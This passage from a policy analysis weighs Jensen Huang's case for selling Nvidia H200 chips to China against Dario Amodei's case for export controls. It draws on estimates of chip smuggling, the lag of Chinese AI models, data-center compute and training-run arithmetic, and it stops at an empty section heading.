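Huang also said that the industry can end any shortage in chip production within two or three years if suppliers see enough demand. He was talking about Nvidia's own suppliers, who can buy machines that China cannot. Even if China could expand as fast, Amodei could reply that two or three years is about the time he hopes to gain. Both men expect China to make its own AI chips eventually, but Amodei cares most about what happens before then, while Huang cares most about who supplies the world afterwards.

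### Why it is hard to leave CUDA

Huang's case depends on developers staying with a platform once they start using it. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is hard to leave because programmers have tailored many parts of AI software to Nvidia's chips.

A team that has built a language model on Nvidia GPUs may want to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. The model is a file of numbers and is easy to copy. The team probably described the model's structure in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and much of that description can stay the same. The hard part is the lower-level code that tells the chip how to carry out each operation.

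A kernel is a small program that does one such operation on a chip. One important kernel handles attention, the step in which a language model calculates which earlier words matter for the next one. Programmers make it fast by dividing the calculation into blocks that fit the small, fast memory inside a particular chip. Another chip has different amounts of memory and different calculating units, so programmers have to find or write a new kernel for it.

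The team also has to replace the libraries that Nvidia supplies, such as cuBLAS, which multiplies large tables of numbers, and NCCL, which moves data between chips working together. Huawei has its own versions, but they behave differently. The team then has to compare the results from the old and new systems. If they don't match, the fault could be in the team's code, in Huawei's software or in the chip. Huang told Patel that developers like CUDA partly because so many people have already tested it. When something breaks, they can usually assume the mistake is their own.

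After all this, the model may still run slowly. Huang said that when Nvidia's engineers tune a customer's software, the model often runs 50% faster, and sometimes two or three times as fast. If tuning matters as much on Ascend, a team without expert tuning could need two or three times as many chips for the same work.

The largest companies have the resources to switch chips. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang admitted this but said that "a lot of work has to go into it", and that buyers in the Middle East or the global south would prefer whatever runs well "out of the box". He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said Anthropic came to use other chips because Google and Amazon invested billions of dollars in it early on, when Nvidia was unable to.

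That explanation is awkward for his argument about China, because if Google and Amazon could use investment to bring a leading developer onto their chips, the Chinese government could use subsidies to bring developers onto Huawei's. The government can also tell companies what to buy. Switching costs matter most to small companies that are free to choose their chips, and China's leading AI developers are not small or entirely free to choose.

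AI may also be reducing the work needed to switch away from CUDA. AI models are well suited to writing fast kernels because a computer can check both the answer and the speed. Patel suggested that this would make it easier for big customers to do without CUDA. Huang replied that they would still need Nvidia's expertise, but he also said that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to write its own kernels. Huawei's engineers can do the same with the models available to them.

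Patel also raised electric cars and smartphones. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese rivals still took much of the market. "We are not a car," Huang said. He argued that a driver can change brands overnight but moving software is slow, citing the long lives of the x86 and Arm chip families. He is right that software takes longer to move, but Apple has switched its Mac computers to a new family of chips more than once, so a determined owner of both hardware and software can do it in a few years.

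### The limits Huang accepts

Huang accepts limits on chip sales to China. In his statement to Congress of December 1, 2026, he wrote that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Within those boundaries, he wrote, America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win". Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

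Huang does not say where the boundary should be in any of these statements. He came closest in December 2025, when he rejected one kind of limit. "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China," he said in Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*, because the Chinese would not accept them. That rules out another chip like the H20, which Nvidia weakened to fit the earlier rules. The H200 meets both of his conditions, because it is a full-strength product and American customers already have something better.

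Huang's argument about developers fits well with selling older chips. CUDA runs on many generations of Nvidia hardware, so a programmer in Shanghai with an H200 writes for the same platform as one in California with a newer chip. The US could therefore withhold its best chips and still keep Chinese developers on CUDA.

But "first" and "more" are only relative to what China has. If America has the newest chips and 10% more of them, it meets both conditions, however many China has. The limit on sales would also rise every time Nvidia released a new generation and the previous one became old enough to sell. Amodei wants to keep China below the number of chips that powerful AI requires, and that number does not change when America buys more. So two people could agree that America should stay ahead and still disagree about almost any particular sale.

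### Can China have enough chips and still need Nvidia's?

Huang often says export controls are pointless because China already has the chips it needs. He also says American chips would give the United States lasting influence there. Patel told him these sounded like "two different statements" and asked how both could be true. Companies that already have enough chips have little reason to depend on Nvidia, so if Chinese companies badly want its chips, the chips must give them something they lack.

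Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." He said Chinese developers can manage with Huawei but would prefer Nvidia, because its chips are easier to program and run more software. When Patel said that better chips mean more compute, Huang disagreed at first, then said that of course Nvidia would be sending China compute. He asked, "So what?", arguing that America would gain from having those developers on its platform.

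Huang has a reasonable reply on this point, although Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, thought that his answers about China "fell flat". "Enough" can mean enough for the uses that worry Washington. In May 2026, Huang said that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs, according to Fox Business. The Chinese army might need only a small share of the country's chips and could take them from other users, while commercial developers would still want more and better ones. If so, a ban would push those developers toward Huawei without affecting the army's supply.

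This reply works only if the extra chips matter a lot to China's developers and very little to its security services, which is hard to believe when the same AI models do both kinds of work. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic held it back from the public so that companies could repair the flaws first. An attacker with a million copies of such a model is more dangerous than one with a thousand, and running each copy takes compute. Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute that China already had in abundance. Even if he is right about training, China would need many more chips to run the model on a large scale.

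Another of Huang's remarks weakens his argument. He told Patel that China has data centers "sitting completely empty, fully powered", to show that it could make up for weak chips by using more of them. But if China already has the buildings and electricity, chips are what it lacks. New H200s could then go into the empty data centers and add to China's compute without replacing any Huawei chips.

Huang also said that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world. He may have been exaggerating, and Patel mentioned estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much as America. But if Huang's figure were correct, China could double its compute by buying one chip for every hundred of equal power in the United States. It would then be hard to argue that China has plenty of compute, and even harder to argue that more chips would make no difference.

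Huang's argument is stronger when he says the benefits of sales outweigh the harm from the extra compute than when he claims the compute is harmless. Patel asked him several times to acknowledge the harm. Huang replied that without sales, America would give up the second-largest computing market in the world and China's software would be built around Chinese chips. "If we lose it, we lose it," he said. "But why do we concede it?" This position is consistent, and it means the case for sales depends on how much the influence is worth.

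### What the influence would be good for

The most likely benefit is commercial. If models from everywhere run best on American chips, customers in India, Africa and Southeast Asia have a reason to buy those chips, and American companies have a lot of influence over technical standards. When Chinese programmers improve open software for Nvidia's platform, American developers can use the improvements too. Huang also told the Senate committee that open models help researchers examine AI and make it more secure, a benefit that, like the commercial ones, doesn't require China to obey anyone.

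A supplier can also threaten to stop supplying. Washington could refuse licenses for the next generation of chips, and Nvidia could withhold support and software updates. The threat would work slowly, because chips that China had already bought would keep running. It would also be hard to use twice, because each interruption would weaken American influence by giving Chinese companies another reason to switch suppliers, despite the difficulty of switching. The United States had already interrupted sales of the H20 for three months in 2025.

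Selling a chip gives the seller no control over how the buyer uses it. An American company that rents out a model can refuse a request, as Amodei proposed, but a chip in a Chinese data center will run programs for either a hospital or the police. CUDA provides the tools for writing those programs, but it does not let Nvidia block them.

Patel asked Huang how it would help America if a Chinese company found the flaws in American software first but did so on Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." When Patel asked how building on American technology would prevent such an attack, Huang said that there was "no guarantee either way". He proposed that American and Chinese researchers talk, and that the two countries agree on what not to use AI for. Such an agreement could be valuable, but the countries could negotiate it without chip sales. Huang thinks that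 treating China as an enemy makes talks less likely, so selling chips might help by improving relations. This would be a different and less certain kind of influence than having developers on CUDA.

Huang has sometimes claimed more, writing in his December 1 statement that America had to win in AI partly to "foster American democratic values around the world" (Kanchwala, *Read Jensen Huang's Full Opening Statement To Congress*). His account of CUDA doesn't explain how chips would do that, and a government can censor its citizens as easily with American hardware as with Chinese hardware.

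Critics in Washington doubt that even the commercial influence would last. After Trump announced the H200 decision, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned Nvidia that China "will rip off its technology" and mass-produce it, as reported in The National's *Nvidia and Trump criticised after China H200 announcement* (2025). That warning is probably too simple, because copying a chip's design would not give China the factories to make it or the software around it. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee a stronger reason for doubt. He pointed out that Xi had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors, and that in December 2025 Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies for the industry. Programmers' habits are unlikely to stop a government willing to spend that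 much to end its dependence on foreign chips.

Huang's favorite precedent is telecommunications. He told Patel that policies like export controls had driven American telecom companies out of most of the world, "to the point where we don't control our own telecommunications anymore". He did not say which policies he meant, and companies lose markets for many reasons. The example still shows his fear that other countries, and perhaps America itself, will have to build on equipment from a Chinese supplier. Amodei had accepted in Davos that such reasoning might hold for telecoms, though not for AI. Huang calls the comparison with nuclear weapons "lunacy" and thinks AI chips are much more like other computing products, which America should sell as widely as it safely can.

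## Whether a shortage of chips holds Chinese AI back

Amodei said in Davos that the heads of Chinese AI companies blame the chip embargo for holding them back. "They explicitly say this," he added, according to SiliconANGLE. Several have come close to saying it, though they differ about how much the shortage hurts.

### What Chinese executives say about chips

In July 2024, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money.

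Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen AI models, spoke at the AGI-Next conference in Beijing on January 10, 2026, ten days before Amodei's remarks. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet customer demand. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) presented the mood that month as a correction to the idea that China was about to catch up.

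On an earnings call in May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had stockpiled enough good chips to train several more generations of models. But on the November call, he said Tencent would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned because of the supply of AI chips.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2025, the team at Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, said it trained on H800s, one of Nvidia's weakened chips for China, and that its American rivals had better chips and more of them. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in other countries.

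A chip shortage is a respectable excuse for a weaker model, so these statements deserve some skepticism. But the speakers also had reasons not to mention a shortage. Beijing wants its companies to show that they can do without American technology, and telling Washington that its controls hurt is more likely to encourage the officials who wrote them than to change their minds. Even Xi admitted in April 2025 that China was short of "key core technologies" and had to "face up to the gap", in remarks that Anthropic's head of national security quoted to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

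Amodei's summary is therefore fair, with one qualification. Liang blamed the bans, but Lin described a lack of compute, which can happen because a company can't buy chips or because it can't afford them.

### How far behind the models are

Hassabis estimated in January 2026 that Chinese developers were about six months behind. Estimates from late in the year are similar or slightly higher. In November, Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers led by six to nine months. Brookings, a Washington research institution, puts the lag at "several months or more" across tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks that models carry out alone.

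The research group Epoch AI measures the lag more formally. It combines the results of many tests into one score, then looks at how long a Chinese model took to reach each score after an American one did. In January 2026 it reported an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Hassabis's and Wang's estimates are both well within that range, and the difference between them is too small to show that China lost ground during 2026.

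These measurements probably understate the gap somewhat. They compare publicly available models, and American companies have held back some of their strongest, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Developers can also tune a model to score well on well-known tests. In Davos, Amodei dismissed R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 model, as "very optimized" for a "finite list of benchmarks", according to SiliconANGLE. He competes with DeepSeek, but the problem is real and affects American models too.

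Months are also an imperfect measure of China's lag, because six months covers a larger difference in ability when AI improves faster. If progress sped up during 2026, a Chinese developer could stay six months behind all year and still fall further behind in what its models can do. For Amodei, who worries about a period of very rapid progress, the difference in ability matters more than when China catches up.

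### How a large shortage can produce a small lag

Wang also estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, yet Chinese models are only months behind. A rough calculation suggests that chips still matter, although critics of the controls often cite the small lag as proof that chips matter little.

Suppose developers in both countries use equally good methods and triple their compute each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for any given result fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed in 2025. Every developer then improves as if its compute were growing twelvefold a year. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes a little over nine months, so a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in that time. Halving that developer's compute would set it back by only another three months or so.

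The assumptions are crude, and a country's total compute differs from the amount behind its best model. But under these assumptions, a sevenfold shortage would cause a lag of about six to nine months. Even a severe shortage can produce a short lag when everybody is advancing quickly.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run, because a company can concentrate its resources on a single model. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its widely quoted cost of $5.576 million assumed a price of $2 per hour on an H800 chip, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. Roughly 2,000 chips could do that in two months. The figure covers only the final run, as Gregory Allen told the House science committee in 2025. It leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later stages of training, and the cost of running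 the model for users.

DeepSeek had also started with a good supply of chips. High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns it, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. DeepSeek's success shows how much a skilled team can do with a moderate number of American chips, but it is little evidence of what a team could do with none.

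Chinese developers can also learn from American ones without repeating their work. Researchers in both countries publish many of their methods, which saves readers from having to run the same experiments, including the failed ones. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, saves more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that when a Chinese developer collects answers from an American model, American data centers do the calculating, so the developer can use its own chips for something else. Other Chinese companies can then distill that developer's model, which can spread the benefit across the industry.

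It is harder to establish how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The most serious public accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Yu's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (2026) reported that K3 approached the performance of leading American systems with relatively little compute. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported the accusation and said Moonshot had not responded to a request for comment.

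In a statement translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, China's Commerce Ministry answered such charges by saying that many American companies distill Chinese models too. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle the question about compute. A developer that is behind gains more from copying than one that is ahead. Distillation also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it take the lead, since the best answers it can collect come from a model that already exists.

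### Where the shortage shows

If the chip shortage adds only months to the lag, its effects should be easier to see elsewhere. Lin described one effect in Beijing, where he said that a company with few chips has to choose between using them to serve customers and using them for research. An American developer can try many ideas at once and drop the ones that fail, while a Chinese developer with a fraction of the compute has to guess earlier which idea will work or wait for someone else to find out.

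Longer gaps between releases would also leave users of Chinese models further behind. If Moonshot expects its interval to double to a year, it must now release a major model about every six months, so its newest model is on average three months old. With yearly releases, the average age would be six months. Even if each new Kimi launched as close to the frontier as K3 did, Moonshot's customers would typically be using a model three months further behind than they do now, and just before each release it would be a year old. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, a domestic chip industry that is still maturing, and an American crackdown on distillation. That lag would be at the upper end of Wang's range, but it would not be a collapse.

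The number of users a company can serve should be the clearest sign of a chip shortage, because every user takes compute, and inside China it probably is. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds what Huawei can supply, and that Huawei has shelved plans to sell them around the world.

Most leading Chinese models are open, so cloud companies outside China can download them and run them for their own customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's advantage in chips and cloud services therefore helps Chinese models spread. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, observed in September 2025 that Western hardware was still generating most of the text from DeepSeek's models. A shortage of chips in China does not stop a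 Chinese model from becoming popular in Brazil, but it does mean that other companies earn much of the money from running it there.

### Measuring a data center from above

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes how much compute its companies have, so researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated the compute at one of China's largest AI sites partly by studying the roofs of its buildings.

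Huawei owns the site, which is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the cooling equipment on each building. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. One of the site's three zones had so few cooling towers that Epoch AI ruled out powerful AI chips there. The other two had four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

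They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapor over a cooling tower. In others, the fans left colored smears, which appear when something moves while a satellite is photographing it. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were operating.

Epoch AI inferred which chips the site uses from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, because satellite images don't show the chips inside. It concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76% as much work as an Nvidia H100, so the whole site matches about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

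The figure of 81,000 is uncertain, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. But even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's compute, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is about right. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2 already has more than a million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its directory of data centers, projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 by early 2028, when another building should open with newer Ascend chips.

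Comparing single sites exaggerates the national difference, which Wang puts at seven to one. But the size of a single site still matters, because it is easier to train a model on a million chips in one place than on the same number spread across a dozen provinces.

Chhabra told the senators that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and compute and "meaningfully lags only on compute". American developers often complain about a lack of electricity, but China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, according to Chhabra.

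Brookings adds a cause that Chhabra left out, which is that Chinese companies have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. Even without export restrictions, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer chips than American companies, so Amodei can't attribute the whole sevenfold difference to the embargo. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to money, because the chip shortage also reduces spending and revenue. Tencent cut its spending partly because there were not enough chips to buy, and a company that can't get good chips will find it harder to earn the revenue to buy more.

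### The chips that reached China anyway

The embargo was never complete, which is the larger complication for Amodei. China legally imported many American chips, including almost $18 billion worth of H20s before sales halted in April 2025, and smugglers brought in others.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

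Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false or overstated allegations, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by what each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give similar results, and they roughly do.

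The estimate still depends on large guesses. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000. Nobody has shown that the remaining 50,000 went to China.

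Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It chose 25% as its middle value, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two earlier estimates broadly agree with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

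SemiAnalysis's estimate is much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) repeats the firm's claim that "more than 1.5GW" of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the power the chips draw. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight of the newer B200s draws about 14. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the servers, it equals about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, which do as much work as 2.1 million H100s. Either figure is well above Epoch AI's median, although SemiAnalysis counts almost another year of smuggling.

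The public evidence that servers reach China through other countries comes from trade statistics. The server imports that China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China. The figures differ because Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore shows how much arrives through other countries.

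Most servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues also looked at prices. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is far more than an ordinary server and about the price of one full of advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

This is good evidence that a lot of expensive AI hardware reaches China indirectly, but weaker evidence for the 1.5 gigawatt figure. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts if they all held B200s. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes that these statistics miss, such as re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source. For those, it relies on private information that it sells to subscribers. Customs records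 also don't identify the chips in the servers, and some AI chips can legally be shipped to China through a third country, as H20s could before April 2025.

A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* independently found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Across 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Both analyses support large-scale smuggling, but the true total could be several times smaller than SemiAnalysis's estimate.

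Other cases are well documented but involve few chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model, but the purchases show that the controls did not reliably stop even the buyers Washington worries about most.

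### Renting what they could not import

None of the smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Such remote use was largely legal until a new US rule in November 2026. Early that month, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese companies could even build data centers in the United States and use them from China.

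Moonshot has been accused of using more than one of these routes. In July, Kratsios accused it not only of distillation but also of acquiring servers with the GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In November, Bloomberg obtained documents showing a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers in China with the similar B300 chip (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server held the usual eight chips, the deal covered only 256 chips, so it is better evidence of how easily Moonshot could get banned chips than of how it built K3.

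Nobody seems to have a reliable total for remote access. Moonshot's forecast is the best clue to its importance, because a company would not expect its releases to take twice as long without chips abroad unless it did much of its training on them. Comparisons of the compute inside each country, such as Wang's, may therefore understate the compute Chinese developers could use in 2026.

Chinese developers wanted more chips than they had, and went to great trouble and expense to get them. Smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, according to Epoch AI. This supports the conclusion Amodei draws from the executives' complaints, that chips are the bottleneck. If Kratsios is right about K3, the best counterexample also fails, because Moonshot used American chips and copied an American model to match its American rivals.

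But the same evidence counts against Amodei's confidence in the controls. He had expected smugglers to struggle to hide $10 billion of trade. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2026, they moved more than that in a year. The trade eventually showed up in the statistics, but by then the chips were in China. The six-to-nine-month lag resulted from a leaky embargo, and no one has observed the effect of a tight one.

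Huang's claim that China already has all the chips it needs is weaker. Chinese buyers would not be paying double for more chips if they had enough, and Huawei would have little reason to delay exports if it had met demand at home. The claim may still hold for the Chinese army. Huang has a stronger argument that a ban does not keep advanced AI out of China, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier through four years of export controls.

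Smuggling and renting chips also weaken Huang's warning that a ban drives developers to Huawei. When Moonshot could not buy Nvidia's chips, it looked for them in Thailand and Europe. As long as those routes stayed open, many Chinese developers could keep writing for CUDA without any legal sales. If the November rule closes them, Moonshot will have to choose between slower releases and Chinese chips, and its next few models should show how much the American chips had helped.

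## How much computing power H200 sales could add

Legal H200 sales would add to the chips that Chinese companies already make, smuggle and rent. How much computing power they would add depends on how good the H200 is, how many China can buy, and how many comparable chips Huawei can produce in the meantime.

### How the H200 compares

The table gives each chip's speed in trillions of operations a second on 8-bit numbers, its memory size, and its memory bandwidth in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) a second. Most of the speeds and bandwidths come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) and from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei. The rest are Nvidia's specifications.

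| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 17,500 | 288 | 22 |

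Rubin was due in the second half of 2026 and the 950DT in the last quarter of that year. The 910C's figure is for 8-bit integers because the chip has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the kind developers use in training.

The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a ratio of 13, but it seems to compare the H20's ordinary speed with a speed the H200 reaches only when many of the numbers are zero. The H200's specified speed is also about a third higher than the 910C's, and the real difference is probably larger. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, which calculates as fast as an H200.

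Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is writing an answer. A model made up of 80 billion 8-bit numbers takes up 80 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip has to fetch all 80 gigabytes from memory, which takes an H200 about 17 thousandths of a second. The arithmetic takes less than one ten-thousandth of a second, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. An H200 could write about 60 tokens a second, and an H20, which calculates much more slowly, could write about 50. Companies reduce the waiting by using each fetch to serve many users at once, but memory usually remains the limit.

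In training, the developer already has the text, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens together. Most of the time therefore goes into arithmetic, and an H20 would take almost seven times as long as an H200.

Processing a user's prompt is also mostly arithmetic, because the chip can work on all the words at once. Huawei designed the 950PR for that job. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did so because it could get plenty of slow memory but little fast memory, which it saved for the 950DT.

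### A training run on 100,000 H200s

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the length of the run. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which developers have long used for training. Chips in a large cluster lose time waiting for data from one another, so 40% of full speed is a reasonable assumption. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. With 100,000 chips, the total is:

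100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 operations and training xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10^26. The example run would therefore be about 16 times as large as GPT-4's and two-thirds as large as Grok 4's. It would use 240 million chip-hours, over 80 times as many as DeepSeek's final run.

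The total rises in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 H200s, it is 3.4 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than it took to train GPT-4. With 890,000, one estimate of the most China could buy under the January rule, it is 3.0 × 10^27. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double each figure.

Frontier training runs have grown since Grok 4. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that growth continued, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 operations, twelve times as many as in the example. A Chinese company would need more than a million H200s to complete a run of that size in 100 days.

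No company is likely to use all its chips that way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, leaving the rest for final training runs and serving customers. Several Chinese companies would also share the chips China bought. With 100,000 H200s, one of them could train a model on the scale of those from mid-2025. It would probably be better than Grok 4 because methods have improved, but that compute alone would not bring the company to the frontier of late 2026.

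### A few hundred thousand chips or several million

The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2025 that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The estimates made that winter differ mainly because they are based on different numbers of chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considered unlimited H200 sales to China. It put Chinese demand at more than 2 million chips in a year, according to Carnegie. The institute compared only the computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited sales would reduce that ratio to between about 1.2 and 6.7.

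That range is wide partly because nobody knew how much China would spend. It also depends on whether American developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers. A B300 calculates three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. An H200 can store 4-bit numbers but can't calculate with them directly.

McGuire assumed sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split those 3 million chips equally and each put its share in one place, each company would have a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

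The January rule, which caps China's purchases at half of American ones, allows far less. Using Epoch AI's sales data, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them for use in the United States. Half of that American share is 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of roughly 40,000 more, for a total of about 890,000. If officials also licensed the H100 and the other chips that qualify, the total would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents. Other estimates of the cap are similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites just under a million H200s, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites up to a million chips.

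These figures are upper limits that don't account for how many chips Washington would license or Beijing would let in. Nvidia's suppliers also might not have kept up. CNAS points out that SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had already sold its whole output for 2026.

### How much the full quota would narrow the gap

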